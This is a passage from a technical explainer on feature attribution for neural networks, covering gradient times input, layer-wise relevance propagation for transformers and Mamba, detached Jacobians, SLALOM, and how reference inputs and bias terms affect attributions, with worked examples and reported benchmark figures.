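$$r(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d} \textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}, \qquad \ell = \frac{w^\top h}{r(h)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates of $h$, $\ell$ is the logit of one token, and $w$ combines that token's weights with the layer's learned scaling. Suppose $h = (1, 7)$ and $w = (10, 5)$. Then $r = \sqrt{(1 + 49)/2} = 5$ and $\ell = (10 + 35)/5 = 9$.

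First leave the scale $r$ free, so that the derivative includes its dependence on $h$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i} = \frac{w_i}{r} - \frac{(w^\top h) \, h_i}{d \, r^3}$$

This gives $2 - 0.18 = 1.82$ for the first coordinate and $1 - 1.26 = -0.26$ for the second. Multiplying each value by its coordinate gives $1.82$ and $-1.82$, which sum to zero.

The sum is zero for any $h$ and $w$. Doubling $h$ also doubles $r$, so the logit stays at 9. More generally, $\ell(\alpha h) = \ell(h)$ for every $\alpha > 0$, and differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives $\sum_i h_i \, \partial \ell / \partial h_i = 0$. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove the same fact for any differentiable loss and use it to explain how the final normalization stops a model from lowering its loss just by enlarging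 $h$. Practical versions of RMSNorm add a tiny constant under the square root, so the sum is very close to zero instead of exactly zero.

Freezing the scale means treating $r$ as the constant 5. The derivatives are then $w_i / r$, or 2 and 1, and multiplying them by $h$ gives 2 and 7, which sum to the logit, 9. LayerNorm, an older layer used in BERT and GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates and adds a learned bias. The subtraction is linear, so the products still account for it, but they leave out the bias's contribution to the logit.

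The value of $-1.82$, calculated with the scale free, correctly shows that a slight increase in the second coordinate lowers the logit. The values of 2 and 7, calculated with the scale frozen, are the coordinates' contributions to the weighted sum that produced this logit. Neither calculation gives the effect of removing a coordinate. Setting the second coordinate to zero reduces the scale from 5 to 0.71 and raises the logit to 14.1, although the frozen calculation attributes 7 of the original 9 points to that coordinate.

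### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that divide the output by working backward through the network. It starts with the logit as the "relevance" of the output, and at each layer it passes the relevance on to that layer's inputs. The guiding principle is conservation: the total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, so that the features' shares finally sum to the logit. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and weights $W_{ij}$, the standard rule is

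$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj} + \varepsilon_j} R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum. At an activation function such as ReLU, which acts on one number at a time, the relevance passes through unchanged.

A programmer rarely needs to code these rules layer by layer. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements LRP as the input times a modified gradient, computed in a single backward pass. Most of the modifications freeze part of a function, treating it as a constant when computing the gradient. For example, the activation function SiLU, $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, multiplies $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1. With $\sigma(x)$ frozen, SiLU becomes multiplication by a constant, so gradient times input conserves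 its total.

The method requires access to the model's internal computations, and each type of layer needs a suitable rule. Omissions are easy to make. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early LRP code for transformers did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks, which make up a large part of each layer. *Revisiting LRP* notes that LRP methods for transformers have ignored the encoding of each token's position, which also breaks conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which tries to avoid the need for separate code for each architecture by applying rules to the individual operations that automatic-differentiation software records during the forward pass.

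Products of two quantities that both depend on the input are harder to handle. The most important case is attention, where each position in the text takes a weighted average of vectors, called values, from the other positions, and both the weights and the values depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and LayerNorm as the main causes of unreliable gradient explanations. Its remedy for attention, now often called CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the values.

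*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values. It uses a first-order Taylor approximation to pass the weights' half through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights, to the vectors from which the model computed those scores. *AttnLRP* takes about as much computation as one backward pass, and Achtibat and colleagues tested it on models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b.

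The product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ shows how much depends on this choice:

| Treatment of the product | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1$ frozen | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| $x_2$ frozen | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Relevance split in half | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The last three rows all conserve the output of 6, so conservation cannot be used to choose among them. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 6. Only the first row assigns 6 to each feature, and it does not conserve the output.

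### Relevance propagation for Mamba

Mamba is an architecture that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running state, instead of using attention. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, derived rules for it by looking for the places where gradient times input fails to conserve relevance. They found three:

- the SiLU activation, where they freeze $\sigma(x)$;
- the running state, whose update uses coefficients that depend on the current input, where they freeze the coefficients;
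- the gate, which multiplies the result by another function of the input and doubles the relevance, as in the first row of the table above.

For the gate, they treat half of the product as a constant, which gives the half-and-half split in the last row. Freezing one factor also restores conservation, but it did worse in their experiments. The user makes these changes to the gradient computation, without changing the model's outputs, and then computes gradient times input once.

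Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested conservation by plotting the sum of the attributions against the output score for each example, using a language model with 130 million parameters on film reviews and a vision model on ImageNet. With ordinary gradient times input, the sums were far from the output scores. MambaLRP's sums were much closer, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the biases in the linear and convolution layers. This confirms that the rules work as derived, but it is not evidence that the individual shares are right, as the product example shows.

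### Carrying contributions forward

DecompX, which Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, designed for transformer classifiers such as BERT, works from the input to the output. It stores the vector at each position as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and carries the parts through the network without merging them. At the start each token's vector consists only of its own part. The method then handles each component as follows:

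1. In an attention layer, it freezes the attention weights and takes the weighted average of the parts that belong to the same input token.
2. In a LayerNorm layer, it freezes the standard deviation and divides every part by it.
3. At an activation function $g$, it multiplies every part by the frozen slope $g(z)/z$, where $z$ is the total that enters the function.
4. Where the model adds a bias, it divides the bias among the parts, with larger shares for parts that are long and point along the bias vector.

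The final classification layers follow the same rules, so the method ends with one number per token and class. For each class, these numbers sum to the logit, with the biases included. The method takes a single forward pass and gives attributions for all the classes at once, but the pass is computationally heavy because each of the $N$ token positions carries $N$ vectors instead of one.

For SiLU, the slope $g(z)/z$ is $\sigma(z)$, the quantity that MambaLRP freezes, so DecompX and the LRP variants with frozen attention are closely related. They differ mainly in how they treat the bias, which DecompX spreads over the tokens by a rule that Modarressi and colleagues chose after preliminary experiments. Leaving the biases out barely changed DecompX's test scores, though including them helped give individual tokens a meaningful sign.

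Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX by masking the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell. On film-review sentences, the average drop was 0.627 for DecompX, 0.340 for integrated gradients and 0.310 for gradient times input. The comparison favours DecompX more than it should, because for the gradient methods they scored each token by the length of its attribution vector. This discards the sign, so a token that counted strongly against the prediction could rank near the top. They lacked the resources to test DecompX on GPT-2 or larger models.

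### The detached Jacobian

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applied freezing to complete language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. It computes a "detached Jacobian" for each model. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs, and this one is detached because the derivative calculation treats the attention weights, the scale in each normalization layer, and the nonlinear factor in each activation function as constants. The forward computation stays the same, so the model produces exactly its usual output and needs no retraining.

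With these quantities frozen, everything that remains is a chain of matrix multiplications and additions. The vector $y$ from which the model predicts the next token is then

$$y = \sum_i J_i \, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of input token $i$ and $J_i$ is the detached Jacobian for that token. Each $J_i$ depends on the whole prompt, and one has to compute it afresh for every prompt. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the token vectors have 3,072 coordinates and each $J_i$ is a matrix with 3,072 rows and as many columns. Someone who wants only the attributions for a single logit does not need the full matrices. One backward pass through the detached model is enough, followed by a multiplication with the input, which is the same procedure as MambaLRP. The full matrices are useful for other purposes, such as finding which directions in the input vectors a prediction depends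 on most.

Golden compared the sum with the model's actual output for two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The relative error was about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic. Because the error shrinks as precision increases, it is rounding error, and the reconstruction is exact for practical purposes. This result should hold for other prompts too, because the reconstruction is an algebraic identity.

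The identity has no term for biases, so it holds only for models without them. Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 have no biases in their linear layers, and their RMSNorm layers add none. The tiny errors support this, since a bias on the path from input to output would normally leave part of the output unexplained. A bias that affected only the attention weights would not add to the error, because the method freezes those weights. BERT and GPT-2 have biases throughout, and Qwen 2 has them in its attention layers. On such models the same procedure leaves part of the output unexplained, and the user has to report that part separately or divide it among the tokens.

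### What an exact reconstruction leaves open

Reconstructing one output exactly is a weak test of an attribution, because bad shares can also sum to the right total. The detached Jacobian follows the model's own computation, but its low error at one input does not show that it predicts the output at any other. Golden states that the matrices will be extremely different at inputs a short distance away, and adds that this may matter less for language models, whose inputs are always whole tokens. But users usually want to know the effect of removing or replacing a token, which is a large change.

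Removing a token changes the frozen quantities. Suppose an attention layer gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each, and their values are 4 and 2. The output is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3$, and the frozen decomposition gives the tokens contributions of 2 and 1. Removing the second token raises the output to 4, because attention weights always sum to 1 and the first token's weight rises to 1. The second token's positive contribution wrongly suggests that removing it would lower the output to 2.

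Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, tried to measure how much of the gradient is lost by freezing the attention weights and normalization scales. They split the gradient into the part that passes through these quantities, which freezing discards, and the part that passes through everything else. In sentiment classification on short sentences, the discarded part had an average size of 0.0006 and the rest 10.35. In English-to-German translation, the figures were 2.26 and 15.05, so the discarded part was about 15% as large as the rest. How safe it is to freeze these quantities therefore depends on the task.

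However, gradients measure only small changes, and the two-token example involves a large one. Yang and colleagues also deleted the top-ranked fifth of the tokens in longer film reviews. The probability of the predicted class fell by 30.56 points with the usual integrated gradients and by 46.08 when they first froze the attention weights and normalization scales. Freezing can therefore improve a ranking even though it leaves out real effects. In translation it made almost no difference (68.23 against 67.92). The model in the sentiment experiments was not strictly unmodified, because Yang and colleagues had replaced its activation function with ReLU during fine-tuning.

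### Relevance propagation against leave-one-out

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues compared relevance propagation with the effect of removing single tokens. They fine-tuned BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST (sentences) and IMDB (longer texts). For each text, they blocked attention to one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted logit. They correlated these changes with each method's attributions and averaged the correlations over the texts.

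They also ran a deletion test, removing tokens cumulatively in two runs, one starting with the least relevant token and the other with the most relevant. A larger difference between the model's average outputs in the two runs means the method better separates important tokens from unimportant ones. Attention rollout, one of the comparison methods, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network.

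| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion test, SST | Deletion test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP, which freezes the attention weights, agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP accounts for more of the model. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's approximation at the softmax. When several raw attention scores are large and nearly equal, small changes barely affect the weights, but removing a token affects them a lot. A first-order approximation misses this larger effect. When they replaced AttnLRP's treatment with CP-LRP's layer by layer, agreement improved most in the middle and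 later layers.

A second cause of disagreement is that the results of the rules for products depend on the order of multiplication. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, the output is 24. Software that computes $x_1 x_2$ first gives the features relevance of 6, 6 and 12, while software that computes $x_2 x_3$ first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each feature 24 in both cases. You et al. confirmed the effect on two small image networks that computed the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks correlated at 0.79, whereas those of integrated gradients were identical. But integrated gradients correlated negatively with leave-one-out ($-0.37$) in this experiment, so a method can give identical attributions for identical functions and still disagree with the effect of removing features.

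A ranking can be useful even if it agrees poorly with leave-one-out. On IMDB, both versions of LRP scored more than twice as high as leave-one-out in the deletion test. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so removing one word changes little and leave-one-out gives small, noisy numbers. But because the correlations are low, an LRP score of 2 can't be read as "removing this token would lower the logit by 2". The study covers only BERT and small networks, and blocking attention to a token may produce inputs unlike those in training.

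### Two scores per token

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that no set of attribution scores can, in general, predict the effects of removing tokens from a transformer's input. If an attribution predicted every removal from a text correctly, the model would have to behave like an additive function on every shortened version of that text, assigning each token a weight and outputting the sum.

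The proof uses texts that repeat one word. If the word is "perfect" and its weight is 1.5, an additive function must rise by 1.5 with every repetition. In a transformer, each repetition contributes the same value vector, and the attention weights sum to 1, so the layer averages identical vectors and returns the same vector however many times the word repeats. The later layers also receive the same input, so the output stays constant. A transformer can therefore be additive only if its output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

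The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position and would let a model distinguish one repetition from five. A fixed token at the start of every text, which BERT normally has, would also make the average depend on the number of repetitions. In principle, later layers could use this information to undo the averaging. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size could not learn to do this for all possible texts. To test this, they trained standard transformers with positional embeddings on texts made from a ten-word vocabulary and labeled by an additive rule. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant as "perfect" was repeated, while simple fully connected networks learned the rule well.

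Leemann and colleagues propose to explain transformers with two numbers per token instead of one. Their Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM) assigns each token a value $v_i$ and an importance $s_i$, and approximates the model's output as

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

A token's value is the output it would produce on its own, and its importance determines how much weight it gets relative to other tokens. In the example with two tokens, the values are 4 and 2 and the importances are equal, so SLALOM outputs 3. Without the second token, SLALOM correctly outputs 4.

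SLALOM needs only the model's outputs. For a text with $n$ different tokens, $2n - 1$ forward passes would in theory determine all the scores, but this calculation is numerically unstable. Leemann and colleagues therefore fit the scores to a larger sample. One version uses random pairs of tokens, which take little compute, and another uses copies of the text with some tokens removed.

In tests that removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM's predictions of the output had up to 70% less error than those of the next best method. Its token rankings, though, were no better than those of existing methods. In a test that deletes the top-ranked tokens, where lower is better, the version fitted to shortened texts averaged 0.032, the same as sampled Shapley values, and LRP scored 0.041. SLALOM is thus more useful for predicting the effect of deletions than for ranking tokens. It resembles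 a single attention layer, so it can miss what a deep model does with word order or particular combinations of words. Leemann and colleagues also found it less reliable for Mamba, which has no attention.

### Matching the method to the situation

The table assumes that the user explains one output at a time. If a total depends on the biases, the gap is zero only when the model has no biases or the method divides them among the features.

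| Situation | Method | Access and passes | What the numbers sum to | What the method ignores or freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only outputs are available, and the question is about removing one feature | Leave-one-out | Outputs; $d + 1$ forward | Nothing in particular | Joint effects of removing several features |
| Only outputs are available, and the shares must add up | Sampled Shapley values | Outputs; many forward | $f(x) - f(x')$, if each sample adds all the features in turn | The orders it does not sample |
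| The user wants to predict the effect of deleting several tokens from a transformer's input | SLALOM | Outputs; forward passes on a sample of texts | The products $\alpha_i v_i$ sum to an estimate of the output | Word order and most combinations of words |
| The question is about small changes to the input | Gradient times input | Gradients; 1 forward, 1 backward | Nothing in particular; close to zero just before a final normalization | Curvature and interactions |
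| The shares must add up relative to a chosen reference input | Integrated gradients | Gradients; 1 forward and 1 backward per point | $f(x) - f(x')$, apart from integration error | Behaviour away from the straight line |
| The user wants a fast ranking of tokens in a transformer | CP-LRP or AttnLRP | Internal computations; 1 forward, 1 backward | The logit, apart from biases | CP-LRP freezes the attention weights; AttnLRP approximates their effect |
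| The user wants signed shares for every class of a BERT-style classifier | DecompX | Internal computations; 1 enlarged forward | The logit, with biases divided among the tokens | Changes in attention weights, scales and slopes |
| The user wants to account for one logit of a language model without biases | Gradient times input on the detached model | Internal computations; 1 forward, 1 backward | The logit, apart from rounding | Changes in attention weights, scales and gates |
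| The model is Mamba | MambaLRP | Internal computations; 1 forward, 1 backward | The logit, apart from biases | Changes in the state coefficients, scales and activations |

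## Choosing the reference input and accounting for what is left over

Feature attributions for an unmodified model usually leave part of the output unassigned to any feature. This leftover is either the reference term $f(x')$ or the input-dependent bias $b(x)$ in $W(x)x + b(x)$. The two are easy to confuse because both come from the network's biases, but one can be zero when the other is large.

### Both leftovers in the small network

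The small network from the first section was $f = 3 \max(0, x_1 - 1) + 2x_2 + 0.5$. At the input $(2, 2)$ its ReLU is active, and the function there is the same as

$$3x_1 + 2x_2 - 2.5.$$

Gradient times input gives 6 and 4, and adding $b(x) = -2.5$ to their total of 10 gives the output of 7.5. At $(0, 0)$ the ReLU is inactive, the function is $2x_2 + 0.5$, and the reference term is 0.5. In any ReLU network, $f(0)$ is the input-dependent bias at zero, because $W(0)$ times a zero input is zero. The bias differs between the two inputs because the ReLU switches on between them and adds $3 \times (-1)$ to the bias.

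Gradient times input ranks $x_1$ first, while integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ gives 3 and 4 and ranks $x_2$ first. Setting the output bias of 0.5 to zero removes the reference term, but gradient times input still gives 6 and 4, and the leftover $b(x)$ becomes $-3$. Deleting the inner bias as well makes 6 and 4 sum exactly to the output, but it changes the function, which now outputs 10. So a developer who checks that a model outputs roughly zero for an empty input learns very little about the leftover at the input they want to explain.

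### When the leftovers are zero

Both leftovers are zero in a ReLU network without biases, because its scaling property gives $f(0) = 0$ and makes the gradient-times-input attributions sum to $f(x)$.

A zero reference term requires less. Ancona and colleagues point out that a zero input produces a zero at every hidden unit if the network has no biases and its activation functions are zero at zero. Tanh is zero at zero, but it flattens out for large inputs. At $x = 2$, a single tanh unit outputs 0.96, while gradient times input gives 0.14. The other 0.82 is left over, even though the unit has no bias and its reference term is zero. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) calls this kind of leftover an implicit bias.

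Most networks in use have both leftovers. BERT and GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position to the token vectors, so they receive a nonzero input even when every token vector is zero. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which subtracts a stored average from each internal value and so acts as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these stored averages are often much larger than the network's explicit biases.

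RMSNorm has no bias, but zero is a poor reference for it for another reason. In the earlier example with $h = (1, 7)$ and $w = (10, 5)$, the logit is 9 at every positive multiple of $h$ and 0 at zero. Nearly all of the rise along the line from zero to $h$ therefore happens very close to zero, where the tiny constant under the square root affects the gradients. Integrated gradients gives the two coordinates 14.85 and $-5.85$ when the constant is $10^{-5}$, and 16.94 and $-7.94$ when it is $10^{-6}$. Both pairs sum to 9, and both constants are common settings that barely affect the output. Many language models apply such a layer to the token vectors at the start, so an all-zero reference can cause the same problem there.

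### How much the biases matter in trained networks

$b(x)$ carries information about the input, even though it looks like a constant, because it depends on which units the input switches on. In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) measured how much by splitting each class's score into $W(x)x$ and $b(x)$ and letting one part alone choose the class.

| Dataset | Accuracy with both parts | $W(x)x$ only | $b(x)$ only |
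|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90.9% | 71.5% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 66.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 94.7% | 76.1% | 24.6% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Gradient times input covers only the $W(x)x$ part, so it omits evidence that these classifiers need. This fits the large differences Hesse and colleagues measured between gradient times input and integrated gradients on ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

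In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) set the biases of more than 20 trained ImageNet classifiers to zero without retraining them. This made all of them useless except six older networks without batch normalization, and only one of those six lost more than 1% of its accuracy. Anyone can run the same test in a few minutes to check whether biases matter in a particular network.

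### What the reference decides

Integrated gradients handles $b(x)$ by following the output along the whole line from the reference to the input, so the attribution depends on the reference. If the reference for the small network is $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, the reference term is 2.5, which leaves 5 points to divide between the features. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 3 along the whole line, so $x_1$ gets 3 and $x_2$ gets 2. This attribution is complete, but it ranks the features in the opposite order from the zero reference. Neither order is a mistake, because the two references measure different changes in the input. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 has no effect, so $x_1$ contributes 3 from either reference, while $x_2$ contributes half as much from $(1, 1)$ because it changes by half as much.

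*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) separates the effect of the reference from the effect of the path. The reference fixes the total to explain, $f(x) - f(x')$. Replacing the straight line with a curve between the same two points only moves credit between features, so the total stays the same. If the features do not interact, each feature's share also stays the same. The features in the small network do not interact, so every path from $(0, 0)$ gives 3 and 4, and only a different reference can change the order. When features do interact, the path matters. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the straight line from zero gives each feature a half, while a path that raises $x_1$ first gives everything to $x_2$.

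Gradient times input has no explicit reference, but its result depends on where zero lies on the feature's scale. Suppose another team stores $x_2$ with 10 added to every value and adjusts the output bias to keep the network's outputs the same. An input of 2 becomes 12, and gradient times input gives the feature 24 instead of 4. Integrated gradients still gives 4 if the team moves the reference to 10 as well, but 24 if they leave it at zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrated the effect by adding a constant to every pixel value in a set of images. Gradient times input produced different maps for two networks that make the same predictions.

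Even with a fixed reference, the ranking of features can change as the input moves further from it. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function equal to $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. From a zero reference, integrated gradients gives 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$, but 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$. The output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at both inputs, but most of the line from the reference to $(1.5, 1.5)$ lies where $x_2$ matters more.

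### Candidate references

Zero is a sensible reference where it means absence, as with an applicant's debts or the number of times a word occurs. It makes no sense for a column that codes four categories as 0 to 3, an example from *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021). In images, zero usually means black. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compared a black reference with 1,000 random training images. The black reference gave dark pixels little credit even where they were clearly important, and averaging over the training images corrected this.

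The mean of the training data is closer to real inputs, but it may not resemble any of them. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean ImageNet picture is a uniform grey. A blurred copy of the input removes detail but keeps colours and coarse shapes, so a classifier may still recognise the object. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, warn that models trained on blurred or noisy images can be at least as confident about a blurred reference as about the original. The difference in confidence to be explained is then close to zero or negative. Running the model on the reference first reveals this problem.

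For text, BERT and Steerling both have a trained mask token that can serve as the reference. Models trained only to predict the next token usually have no such token, and any other filler is itself an unusual input.

A user can also draw many references and average the attributions, which then sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output at the references. In the small network, averaging over $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ gives both inputs an attribution of 3, even though the two references rank the inputs in opposite orders, so the separate results are worth looking at before averaging. The sample also has to suit the question. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics that averaged over background events, the ordinary collisions from which a classifier has to distinguish a signal. For weather models, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) suggests the average for that day of the year,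 a reference forecast, or another forecast from the same ensemble, depending on the aim of the explanation.

Another approach is to choose a reference input based on the model's output for it. Haug and colleagues describe a proposal to use a point on the decision boundary, where the output favors neither decision. An applicant whom a bank has turned down could then learn how their application differs from a borderline one. But many inputs lie on the boundary. If the approval threshold for the small network's score is 2.5, then $(1, 1)$ and $(1.5, 0.25)$ are both borderline. The first gives attributions of 3 and 2, and the second gives 1.5 and 3.5. A neutral output fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features, so choosing between borderline cases requires another criterion, such as closeness to the applicant.

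Choi and colleagues compute a separate reference for each image. They take one training step that makes the model worse at the predicted class, then alter the image slightly until the original model's output matches that of the worsened model. The predicted probability rises much more steadily along the line from this reference to the image than along the line from a black image. For one network, the rank correlation between position and probability was 0.97 with their reference and 0.69 with the black image. For another, it was 0.95 and 0.28. This result follows partly from the method, since they chose the reference to lower that probability. A small change chosen to lower a model's confidence may also work through a quirk of the model, without removing anything a person would recognise as evidence.

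### Experiments with different references

Changing the reference can matter as much as changing the method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluates methods on 500 ImageNet images using a score based on inserting and deleting pixels, where higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image as the reference, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that adapts its path to the gradients, did best with the mean colour (0.332). The paper's own method did best with the all-zero image (0.345), which was the worst reference for the other two methods.

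Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, tested whether replacing features with reference values removes their effects. They broke the output into the joint effects of sets of features and measured how much effect remained or newly appeared after the replacement, so a lower score is better. On handwritten digits, a reference value of zero scored 1.17 and the mean scored 0.30. On small photographs, zero did better than the mean, scoring 0.66 against 0.80. Filling in features from their distribution given the others scored 0.38 on digits and 0.40 on photographs. Reference values that Ren and colleagues trained scored best, with 0.22 on digits and 0.12 on photographs, as expected since they were optimised for this criterion.

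Ren and colleagues also show with an example how a poor reference distorts Shapley values. The function $(x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 3)$ outputs 1 at $(3, 4)$ and is zero whenever $x_1 = 2$ or $x_2 = 3$. With $(2, 3)$ as the reference, each feature gets a half. With $(1, 1)$, the reference term is 2, $x_1$ gets $-1$ and $x_2$ gets nothing. They call the second result incorrect, though it fully and correctly accounts for the change in output between $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 4)$, a comparison few people would want. In practice, a good reference is hard to identify because a trained network does not come with a formula that shows which input values remove a feature's effect.

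Haug and colleagues compared six kinds of reference on five tabular datasets with four attribution methods. They replaced the top-ranked features with noise and recorded how far the model's accuracy score fell. No reference was best everywhere. Constant values, blurred values, values with added noise and samples from the training data usually did well. Values drawn uniformly from each column's range, and the training example furthest from the input, often did little better than chance. Haug and colleagues had rescaled the continuous columns to a mean of zero, so a constant of zero was also the average, and its good results may not carry over to raw data.

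Kavak and Wachinger ran the most thorough comparison, testing 15 attribution methods on three image datasets and two classifiers. They wanted to know why some recent methods beat integrated gradients with a black image as the reference. These methods use an image generator to find a noise image that corresponds to the input, then integrate along the curved path the generator follows from the noise to the input, so they change both the reference and the path. The table shows averages over the six combinations of dataset and classifier. Deletion tracks the predicted probability as the top-ranked pixels are removed, and insertion tracks it as they are restored. The last column shows the correlation, across random groups of pixels, between a group's summed attributions and the drop in output when that group is removed.

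| Reference and path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation with output drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image, straight line | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 |
| Training images, straight lines | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 |
| Flow generator, its own path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion generator, its own path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 |
| One random noise image, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 |
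| One random noise image, 16 varied paths | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 |
| 16 random noise images, straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 |

Random noise with a straight path did about as well as the flow generator or better, without needing a generator. To separate the effect of the reference from that of the path, Kavak and Wachinger kept the generators' references and straightened their paths. This helped the diffusion generator in 33 of 48 statistical tests and hurt it in 3. It helped the flow generator in 10 and hurt it in 13, so curved paths gave no consistent advantage. They then shuffled the noise images so each picture got another picture's reference, which helped in 33 of 96 tests and hurt in 7. Most of the generators' advantage over a black image therefore came from using noise as the reference.

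The methods in the last two rows of the table each used 16 times as many gradients as the single straight line. With the same number of gradients, averaging over references did better than averaging over paths in 40 of 48 tests, although the two were close on deletion. The best correlation was still only 0.21, so even these attributions poorly predict the effect of removing an arbitrary group of pixels.

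The tests also use a reference, because each removed pixel must be replaced with some value. Kavak and Wachinger used the average colour of the training images. This may favour references that are grey on average, like their noise reference, over a black one. A user who cares about a particular kind of removal should choose a reference that matches it.

### Explaining the difference between two answers

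People often want to know why a model gave one answer and not another. One can then attribute the difference between the two logits, which cancels anything that adds the same amount to both. Suppose the small network's rival answer has the logit $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$. At $(2, 2)$ the difference is $7.5 - 4.5 = 3$, and the two output biases of 0.5 cancel, so the reference term at zero vanishes. The inner bias does not cancel, because only one of the logits contains it. Gradient times input gives 4 and 2 with a leftover of $-3$, while integrated gradients gives 1 and 2, so the two methods still rank the inputs in opposite orders.

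*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) examined how much the bias term contributes to the gap between a trained classifier's two highest-scoring classes. The bias term explained most of the gap in versions with batch or instance normalization. It was not decisive with layer normalization, and it favoured the runner-up with a fourth kind of normalization. Comparing two classes makes the question more specific, but one still has to measure the part of the gap that is not attributed to the input.

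### Reporting the leftover or dividing it

The simplest honest way to handle the leftover is to report it on its own line, so that readers can see how much the features don't explain. For gradient times input on the small network, the report would list 6 for $x_1$, 4 for $x_2$ and $-2.5$ for the biases, which add up to the output of 7.5. For integrated gradients, it would list 0.5 for the reference output, 3 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, which also add up to 7.5.

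A full-gradient decomposition gives a separate line to each bias. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that for any ReLU network,

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j},$$

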